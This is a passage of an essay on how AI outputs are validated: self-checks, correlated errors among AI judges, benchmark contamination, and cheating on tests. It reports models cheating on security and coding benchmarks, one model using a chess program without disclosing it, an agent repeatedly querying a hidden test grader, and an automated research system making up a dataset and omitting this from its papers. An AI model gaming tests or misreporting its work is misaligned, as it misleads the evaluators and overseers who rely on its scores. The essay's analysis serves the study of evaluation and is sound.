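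Weatherson (2009), in *A Reductio for Reliabilism*, objects that two processes produce the belief in the gauge's perfect record. One is the long, unreliable process of checking the gauge against itself. The other is a short deduction, which is reliable, from beliefs that are already justified under reliabilism. If every belief from a reliable process is justified and every belief from an unreliable one is unjustified, this belief is both justified and unjustified, which is a contradiction. Weatherson concludes that reliabilists must give up one of the two rules. If they give up the first, they no longer have to accept the step from the gauge to the tank, and they don't need Kornblith's reply.

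Briesen answers a related worry of Vogel's by saying that reliabilists have to settle which process counts in every case, not just in Roxanne's. That is fair, but his reply is incomplete until they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no completely satisfactory solution exists.

The philosopher Melchior holds that Roxanne's method fails as a check on the gauge because it would give the same result if the gauge were broken. He leaves open whether the method could still provide knowledge, but validation does not require settling that question. Tests made from a program's own output fail as a check for the same reason, and so does a reward that a model can earn in full by giving one answer to everything.

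### When a self-check carries information

A model's review of its own answers can come out negative, unlike Roxanne's. Its value depends on how much more often it approves right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its review approves 90% of its right answers. If the review also approves 80% of the wrong ones, 72% of the approved answers are right, barely more than the original 70%. If it approves only 30% of the wrong ones, 88% of the approved answers are right.

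The second situation is more likely when checking an answer is easier than producing it and involves different mistakes. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, and a mistake in the search is unlikely to recur in the multiplication. Shafayat and colleagues call this a generation-verification gap and expect it in areas such as maths, games and code.

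Comparing separate attempts can also help. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the GSM8K problems with one attempt, 82.5% with a majority vote over three and 88.2% with a vote over nine. Voting can help because careless slips tend to lead to different wrong answers, while correct attempts agree. When three copies of the model instead debated their answers, using nine responses in total, they solved only 83.0%. This may be because copies that read each other's answers no longer make independent mistakes.

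When a model writes code, running the program can supply information that the model did not produce. Chen and colleagues ran each program on test inputs the model had written and showed the model the values of the variables at each stage. The model then looked for faults in what the program had done. They left out the expected outputs, which were the weakest part of the tests, while 91% to 98% of the inputs were valid. After two rounds, all four models had improved on LiveCodeBench, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Results on basic problems were mixed. GPT-4o rose from 76.5% to 79.1% on the stricter version of MBPP, but Claude fell from 89.0% to 87.2% on HumanEval+. The model still has to judge whether the recorded values are right, which would not be necessary with a formal proof checker, for example.

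*Consistency Meets Verification* combines both ideas by running many candidate programs against many tests and looking for agreement. This can filter out a mistake in a single program or test. In the booking example, though, if the model usually leaves out the last day despite the instruction to count it, most of its programs and tests will agree on the wrong answer, 2. A test written by a different model would help only if it counts the last day.

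## One system checking another: separately written programs and AI judges

If a program and its tests share a mistake because one author wrote both, the obvious remedy is a second author. Engineers have used this remedy for critical software since the late 1970s, in a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method should also make testing easier, because a tester can run two versions on a huge number of inputs and look for disagreements without working out the correct outputs. Both uses depend on separate authors making different mistakes.

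### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that a shared set would not remove the common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already come through several million tests.

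Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, more than one would have failed on only about 127 inputs.

Programs from both universities shared the same faults, so the students' schooling does not explain the excess. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a California program failed on all of them. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct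 in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. That fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee had worked out the mathematics of this in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. Two programmers who never communicate both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and over all inputs

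probability that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term, so separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in a thousand makes half of all programs fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. Each program then fails on average once in 2,000 inputs, and two programs fail together once in 4,000 inputs, rather than the once in 4 million that independence predicts.

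How much this matters depends on what the second program is for. A vote among three of the students' programs would have failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program and about one if the programs had failed independently. Comparing two programs would have worked well for finding bugs. When one program failed, a second picked at random failed on the same input only about 2% of the time, so nearly every failure would have shown up as a disagreement. But once the programmers had fixed those faults, the remaining failures would be the ones the two programs share. If the programs also gave the same wrong output, the comparison would show no disagreements.

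### Objections from the method's developers

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They regarded the 27 programs as a casual classroom exercise, too small and too lightly tested to represent the method done properly. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, the programmers had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

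In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had reported failure rates. The specification for the six programs was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

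A separate experiment supports their side better than any of these arguments does. NASA led a project in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. A group that included Kelly ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted every input on which most of the programs failed, whereas a majority vote gives a wrong answer only if the programs fail in similar ways. Knight and Leveson's definition seems right for software in flight, because a system that can't produce an answer has failed too. Joseph's is better for testing, because two programs that fail differently disagree, and the tester notices.

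At UCLA, further tests after acceptance found five more faults, two of which were identical. The numbers are tiny, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion, made in both papers, that ordinary testing removes individual slips but leaves shared misconceptions, because the people who write the tests overlook the same cases as the programmers.

Knight and Leveson concluded that predictions of N-version programming's reliability are too optimistic if they assume the versions fail independently, but not that the method is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, went further and argued that no experiment can justify that assumption at the reliability life-critical software needs. The usual standard for critical aircraft systems is no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

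### What agreement between two judges can show

N-version programming was rare because it was expensive, but language models have made extra versions cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again. Language models also judge each other's answers, and researchers often choose a separate model as the judge so that no model grades itself. Agreement between two such models does not establish that both are right.

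Suppose two equally accurate judges answer a set of yes-or-no questions and agree on 90% of them. The table gives two ways this could happen.

| Share of questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 89.7% | 65% |
| Only one right | 10% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 0.3% | 25% |
| **Agreement** | 90% | 90% |
| **Accuracy of each judge** | 94.7% | 70% |

The figures in the first column come from solving a² + (1 − a)² = 0.9 for the accuracy a. The judges' verdicts alone can't show which column is true.

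The rate at which two judges agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. When they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of the questions, their error rates must average at least 5%. Their average accuracy could then be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Low agreement proves that at least one judge is poor, but high agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if someone has also measured how often the judges err together.

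### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two models gave the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer, by chance |
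|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The chance levels differ because HELM's questions have four options and most of Hugging Face's have ten. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM were above chance.

Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was only 2 points higher for models from the same company, but about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, a common company added about 7 points, a common architecture about 8, and the same difference in accuracy 5. One HELM pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the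 questions they both missed, although no public statement connects the two.

Part of the excess over chance can arise without common training, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the mistakes and the others 15% each, two unrelated test-takers who both err will choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time. A reference that shares a system's errors for this reason is no more useful to a tester than one that shares them for any other reason.

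Wrong labels in the answer key could explain some of the increase in error correlation with accuracy. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors are correct answers that the key marks wrong. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' departures from human ratings were again strongly correlated. But those human ratings are subjective, so the result does not show how much of the effect comes from wrong labels.

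Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity adjusts for the fact that accurate models agree more because both are often right. It also uses the probability a model gives to each option, not just its final choice. They found that judge models favour models similar to themselves, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The second finding is more worrying because people are likely to rely on AI judges most for work they can't easily check themselves.

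### Why a judge flatters weaker models

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for all the other models. The judges systematically overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. The overrating was often greatest for weaker models from the judge's own company.

The inflation formula for right-or-wrong answers explains the pattern when the judge's answers are the reference. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the questions, and that when it and another model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, which is the HELM average. Of the questions the judge gets wrong, a weaker model might also get 80% wrong, and a stronger one 40%.

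| Share of questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Same wrong answer as the judge (gain) | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Right where the judge is wrong (loss) | 4% | 12% |
| **Score from the judge** | 65.6% | 82.8% |

The true gap of 30 points shrinks to about 17. With these figures, a model's score is too high if the model also misses more than 62.5% of the questions the judge misses. Strong models usually stay below that level, but weak ones do not. An exact copy of the judge would score 100% and a perfect model only 80%, so this test cannot identify a model that is better than the judge.

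Kim and colleagues' judges did not read the answers they were grading, as judges usually do in practice. A judge that reads an answer may recognise a correct solution that it would not have found itself, so the results probably overstate the loss for strong models on problems where checking is easier than solving.

### Two kinds of judge that err in the same places

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied five judges that do read what they grade. The judges applied rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as an essay's grammar or the accuracy of a chatbot's reply. Three were fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before giving a verdict. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which write no text and return only a probability for each permitted answer. Because their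 designs differ so much, the two kinds of judge might well make different mistakes.

All the judges evaluated the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs, drawn from seven benchmarks with human ratings. For the criteria with graded levels, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident errors and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same pairs. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. For the Decider's most confident errors, 218 of 252 verdicts (86.5%) repeated the Decider's wrong answer.

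Judges that are all a little too harsh would often agree on wrong answers even if they found different cases difficult. Rao and Callison-Burch allowed for this by checking how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and the same human rating. Those rates predicted that the models would repeat Jev's errors only 50.3% of the time and the Decider's 47.9% of the time. Asking the models to reason harder made little difference. When each company's more expensive model did the judging, 94.8% of verdicts still repeated Jev's confident errors.

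The human ratings are open to some doubt. Where several people had rated a text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions. But the language models also repeated errors on cases where the raters were unanimous. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges never saw. People gave essays by learners of English one of the top two levels 36.3% of the time, while Jev and the three language models each did so at most 4.2% of the time.

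The Decider was the exception on those essays. Its better version matched the human rating 51.0% of the time, about as often as the raters matched each other, while Jev and two of the language models matched it around 15% of the time or less. On these essays, the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than the baseline predicted. So a judge can make different mistakes from the others, though Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain this case. Elsewhere, the Decider may have shared a cause of error with one of the three language models, because its developers' published code uses an OpenAI model from the same family to label part of the training data.

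Shared errors also limit what a second judge can add. In a cascade, a cheap judge grades every case and passes those it is unsure about to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch replayed many cascades on the recorded verdicts. With the cheaper language models as the second judge, the best cascade was 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they set the threshold for passing cases on with the same data they used to measure accuracy. A cascade can beat its second judge only if the first judge keeps some cases that it gets right and the second would get wrong, and with Jev there were few of these. No jury, which pools the judges' verdicts, was reliably more accurate than its best member. The cascades often saved more than half the cost of the best language model, so a cheap judge can be worth using even if it adds little independent evidence.

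### When the judge also ranks the results

All these errors arise unintentionally, but developers can also tailor a search system to the judge deliberately, often for a good reason. Search engines commonly find many candidate passages with a fast method, then rank them with a slower, better model. A language model that can judge whether a passage answers a query is a natural choice for this ranking. If the evaluators grade the results with the same model, they are checking its ranking against its own judgments.

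Suppose that for some query the judge approves 30 passages, of which only 15 are relevant. A system that puts approved passages first will fill its top ten with them and score 100%, although on average only half of those ten are relevant. A second system, built on different principles, has seven relevant passages in its top ten. If the judge approves three quarters of relevant passages and rarely approves irrelevant ones, the second system scores about 53%, so the judge ranks it below the first even though its results are better.

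Clarke and Dietz (2024) make this case in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, a response to a claim that a language model could take over the grading in TREC, a long-running series of public search evaluations. As a demonstration, they entered a submission designed to exploit the automatic grading, and it received an artificially high score. Their objection applies even to a judge that agrees closely with people on the ranking of existing systems. Such a judge can still fail once systems start to use it, because they select the passages it scores too highly. This is selection on the score at the level of single answers, and new queries do not remove it, since a system can apply the judge to those as well.

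### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

AI companies have begun to use their own models to measure themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that companies report how much AI research and development AI performs, how they divide up computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. For the first measure, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

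This is self-validation, since the models rate work that models from the same family took part in. The ratings may still be correct, but a rater could credit Claude with work that people led, perhaps because the records it reads contain Claude's own account of the project. It could also miss work that Claude led.

The February estimate was under 1%, which would have been impossible if the raters had been crediting Claude with 10% of the work that people led. A constant bias of this kind therefore explains at most about one percentage point of the August figure, provided the same raters scored both months in the same way. A growing bias is harder to rule out, because projects in which people and Claude shared the decisions may have been rare in February and common by August, giving a generous rater more chances to err. If the raters wrongly credited Claude with 10% of human-led work in August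 and recognised everything it did lead, the true share was about 18%. If they made no such mistakes but missed a fifth of the work Claude led, it was 32.5%. Claude's share would have risen steeply in either case.

Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access to data and systems comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They are to monitor key metrics such as these, among other tasks. An outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR drew on about 11 weeks of company data and on interviews with staff. METR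 estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

That conclusion fits a large rise in Claude's role, but it does not confirm the 26%, because a doubling of speed is compatible with many different shares of the work. Outsiders also cannot easily check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to read it.

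## Public benchmarks: answers within reach and many submissions

Companies that want evidence from outside their own models can use public benchmarks, which set the same tasks for everyone. Often a fixed answer key or a set of tests grades the answers, so the score need not depend on a judge model. But the tasks, and often the answers, are on the internet, so a model may have learned them in training or may find them while it works. Companies can also try many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

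### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, comes from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a problem that a project's programmers have already fixed. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. That fix must pass all of the hidden tests, which check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

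OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It hired software engineers to review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, three to a task, and dropped the tasks they found faulty. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen some of the solutions in training.

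The first reason comes from an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, they checked for features that the description did not mention. The other seven had various faults.

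One task asks for a change to a program that draws diagrams of other programs. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another task, the tests check all three problems that the original fix solved, although the description covers only one of them.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, but those are easier for models and probably have fewer such faults. If nobody could pass the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. As with the noise ceiling, a score below this limit is not necessarily sound.

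Faulty tests lower the score of a model that has never seen the solutions, but they can also reveal that a model has seen them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The release notes for version 4.1 describe it, but the code in the task is older than that release. A programmer fixing the problem at the time could not have read those notes, so the presence of this information in the model's reasoning counts as leakage.

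Luck is a poor explanation for 31 passes, though it could explain a single one, since programmers often choose similar names. If a model with no inside knowledge had a one-in-ten chance on each of the 82 faulty tasks, it would pass about eight of them, and its chance of passing 31 would be negligible.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Some of that rise may still have been earned, because earlier models may have memorized solutions too, and a model that has memorized a name may also be able to solve the problem without it.

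OpenAI looked for more direct evidence by having GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, original fix and tests for each task, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of the material it was given.

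All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini, given only a task's identification number, reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

This is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not show how much contamination inflated the scores. OpenAI reports that models do better on tasks they have seen, but not how much better or how many tasks they had memorized, and a model might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Even without exact figures, there is a case against relying on the benchmark, because small differences between leading models could easily come from memorization. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

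OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model recited a complete fix.

### Finding an answer during the test

A model that has memorized nothing about a task may still find the answer while working on it. BrowseComp's 1,266 questions require a model to search the web, so evaluators cannot prevent this by disconnecting the model from the internet.

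Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction, dated 6 March, to the model's BrowseComp scores. The highest score came from a set-up in which one copy of the model gave research tasks to others. An improved check found that the model in this set-up had reached the answers to 11 questions in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions. The model still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

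If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have been 85.94%. It used that cruder method for a single copy of the model, where the check found three more cases and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Running the questions again is fairer because the aim is to learn what the model can do without the leak. The number of affected questions can therefore be a poor guide to how much the leak raised the score. Anthropic also found 11 such questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that model answered only five correctly on the second run, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

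Both corrections are small, but they cover only the cases Anthropic detected, and its earlier check had missed these. For Humanity's Last Exam, a similar test with web access, Anthropic had another Claude model search every record for leaked answers, and people then reviewed the records it flagged. If that model misses a leak, the answer still counts toward the score.

Leaks can have a much larger effect when models are free to take any answer they find. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from seven companies on 23 computer-security challenges. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a program. The challenges came from past competitions, and the models could reach the answers during the test.

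Each model attempted every challenge once with no instruction about cheating. Of these 506 attempts, 41.5% passed, but only 26.1% passed without any sign of cheating. All but one model cheated at least once.

A Claude model checked the record of every attempt for cheating. The team found that it missed signs in long records, so they added a program that searched for suspicious actions. The model then rechecked the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. This is more careful than relying on one judge, but the team did not separately measure the model's accuracy as a judge before the study.

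Kouremetis and colleagues overstate how much cheating inflated the models' apparent ability when they attribute the whole gap of about 15 points to it, because a model may take an answer to a challenge it could have solved. Their own results show this. When they repeated the test, the share of attempts that passed without cheating rose to 36.0% with an instruction not to cheat, and to 34.4% with a stricter one that listed the forbidden actions and said that cheating would mean automatic failure.

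The table shows the four models with the most cheated passes in the first test. The numbers are challenges out of 23.

| Model | Passed, no instruction | Passed without cheating, no instruction | Passed without cheating, told not to cheat | Passed without cheating, stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
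| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Only two of GPT-5.4's ten passes were clean, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. But GPT-5.4 solved nine challenges honestly when told not to cheat, so ten is much closer than two to its real ability. With one attempt per challenge, a model's total can vary by about four by chance, so the differences between individual models mean little. Across all the models, the clean results under the two instructions suggest that cheating added about 6 or 7 points to the original pass rate. That is less than half the gap, but far more than the corrections on BrowseComp.

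The instructions reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Signs of cheating appeared in 33.0% of attempts with no instruction, 18.6% with the first instruction and 8.5% with the stricter one. Even with the stricter instruction, eight models had at least one pass obtained by cheating.

Earlier studies of the same benchmark, Cybench, had found much less cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, a US government centre found it in about 0.3% of records, and another research team found it in 3.4% of successful ones. Part of the difference is that the new audit also counted failed attempts to cheat. Its first test also had no rule against cheating, whereas other evaluations may include one by default.

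The system card that corrected the BrowseComp scores also reported a success rate of nearly 100% on Cybench. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic based this figure on raw results, without checking the records for cheating. The figure may still be accurate, since it would be inflated only if the model could access the answers in Anthropic's own runs.

Using a newer benchmark doesn't solve the problem either. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a finding by Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, that Claude Opus models had found the existing solution, instead of working one out, in 18% to 25% of their passes on SWE-bench Pro.

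### Cheating by the newest models

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models on security tasks and found that all of them cheated. It counted as cheating any action that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. When testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

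Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

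These rates can't be compared with those from the security audit because the tasks and rules differ, but they show that a recent release date does not guarantee honest results. A test that gives the models the same opportunities to cheat may inflate Gemini 3.8 Flash's score much more than GPT-6.2 Astra's, and so mislead people about which model is better.

A low rate on one set of tasks may also not carry over to another. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, that a test would measure its ability to play chess. In all 20 games, Astra used a chess program that was available to it, and it did not mention this in its final report. Hoang then added a definition of the model's "own ability" as what it could work out for itself. Astra played the next five games without the program and lost them all.

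Five games is a small sample, but if the model still had an even chance of using the program in each game, the chance of it using the program in none of them would be only about 3%. Hoang argues that tools could reasonably count as part of the ability of a model trained to use them. That is a fair objection to calling the first 20 games cheating. But whether or not they were cheating, the score is misleading if readers take it to measure how well the model plays without help.

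### Choosing the best of many entries

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, has no answer key to leak. A visitor enters any question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. New questions arrive every day, so memorising old ones should help less than on a fixed test.

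Companies can still gain an advantage by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the arena had let a few companies test several versions in private and release only the one that scored best. Meta had 27 versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

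By the best-of-many calculation, luck alone would make the top score among 27 equally good versions about two standard deviations too high. This error fades from the public score only if most of that score comes from votes cast after the company made its choice.

The versions may also differ in ways that new votes would confirm. If a company chooses the version whose style the arena's visitors like best, that version will keep winning there, but it may not be any better at other work. The score is unearned only if the company presents it as evidence of general ability.

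Private testing also gives companies questions and votes they can learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 29.7%. In their experiments, raising the proportion of arena data used in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of questions.

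That experiment shows what a company could gain but is not evidence of what any company did. The test also resembled the training data, so the improvement may not extend to other uses. Some members of the team work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this interest, and the count of Meta's versions is still striking.

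The arena's organisers replied that they invite every company to submit models, and that it is not unfair if some choose to submit more than others. This answers a complaint about equal treatment, but if every company tested 27 versions and published the best result, the published scores could still all be too high.

### Where repeated testing did little harm

Earlier evidence from other benchmarks is somewhat reassuring. Researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for years, and many suspected that they had gradually fitted their methods to that test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on them.

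Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on both tests. Those with higher scores on the old test tended to lose less on the new one, so the later gains were somewhat larger on the new photographs. If researchers had been fitting their methods to the old photographs, those gains should have shrunk or vanished. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and that repeated use of the old test had not caused the drop.

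In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) similarly found little sign of substantial overfitting in most of the more than 100 competitions they studied on the website Kaggle. During a competition, Kaggle scores each entry on one part of the hidden test data and publishes the result. It decides the final ranking on another part, for which entrants see no scores until the end. Comparing the two scores shows how much entrants gained from repeated attempts on the first part.

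These results fit the small selection effect that Xu and colleagues estimated for SWE-bench Verified. They do not contradict OpenAI's evidence of contamination on the same benchmark, because test scores reveal much less about the answers than contamination does. A Kaggle entrant who receives a score of 80% does not learn which cases the model got wrong or what the right answers are. To exploit the test, the entrant would have to piece the answers together from many such scores. A model that has seen the solutions in training, or can find them during the test, does not have to infer them from scores.

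Chatbot Arena falls between these cases. A company that tests a version there has no answer key to copy, but it can receive visitors' questions and votes as well as a score. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are therefore less reassuring about the arena than about a contest that returns only a score.

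## Automated research that sees its own test scores

A company that tests 27 versions of a chatbot still has people deciding what to try next. Automated research systems make those decisions themselves and can work through hundreds of versions in a few days. Most of them repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose a method, often after reading earlier work.
2. Write the code and run the experiment.
3. Score the result.
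4. Keep the most promising results and use them to plan the next proposal.

When time runs out, the system reports its best result, sometimes in a finished paper.

The scores that guide this loop should come from a validation set, which is held-out data that researchers use to choose between versions. The reported score should come from a separate test set that wasn't used to make those choices. If the system sees its test scores during the loop, each round further selects versions based on those scores.

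*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that called the grader of a hidden test 128 times. It had to build classifiers to detect attacks in three datasets of computer-network traffic. The classifiers were sound, but each one gave a probability, and the agent had to choose the threshold above which the classifier would report an attack. It wrote a program that sent one threshold after another to the grader and kept the best-scoring ones, one of which was 0.99992. The paper attributes most of the agent's apparent lead over earlier methods to this tuning, although the benchmark's judge had accepted the result as valid.

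Telling a system not to use its test scores may not be enough if it can still see them. *ASIA* (2026) describes an agent that builds mathematical models from measurements. Test scores were logged to track its progress, and the agent was told not to choose models by them. The paper acknowledges that the scores may have influenced the agent's reasoning anyway.

### Scores above the noise ceiling

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a project from hypothesis to finished paper on their own. The systems' language models may have been trained on any published benchmark, so the team invented a task. Each case is a row of symbols with different shapes and colours, which is accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. For example, a row might be accepted only if it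 has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red.

To test whether the systems would peek at the test labels, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test sets without telling the systems. In half of the runs, they also flipped the same share of the training labels. The flips imposed a noise ceiling of 80% or 70%, so a score well above it would be a sign of leakage.

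Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling in one of its 20 runs, scoring 71%. It had used only part of the data in that run, and luck can easily add a point on a small sample. In another run it made up its own dataset to speed up the work, according to its logs. It disclosed neither change in its papers.

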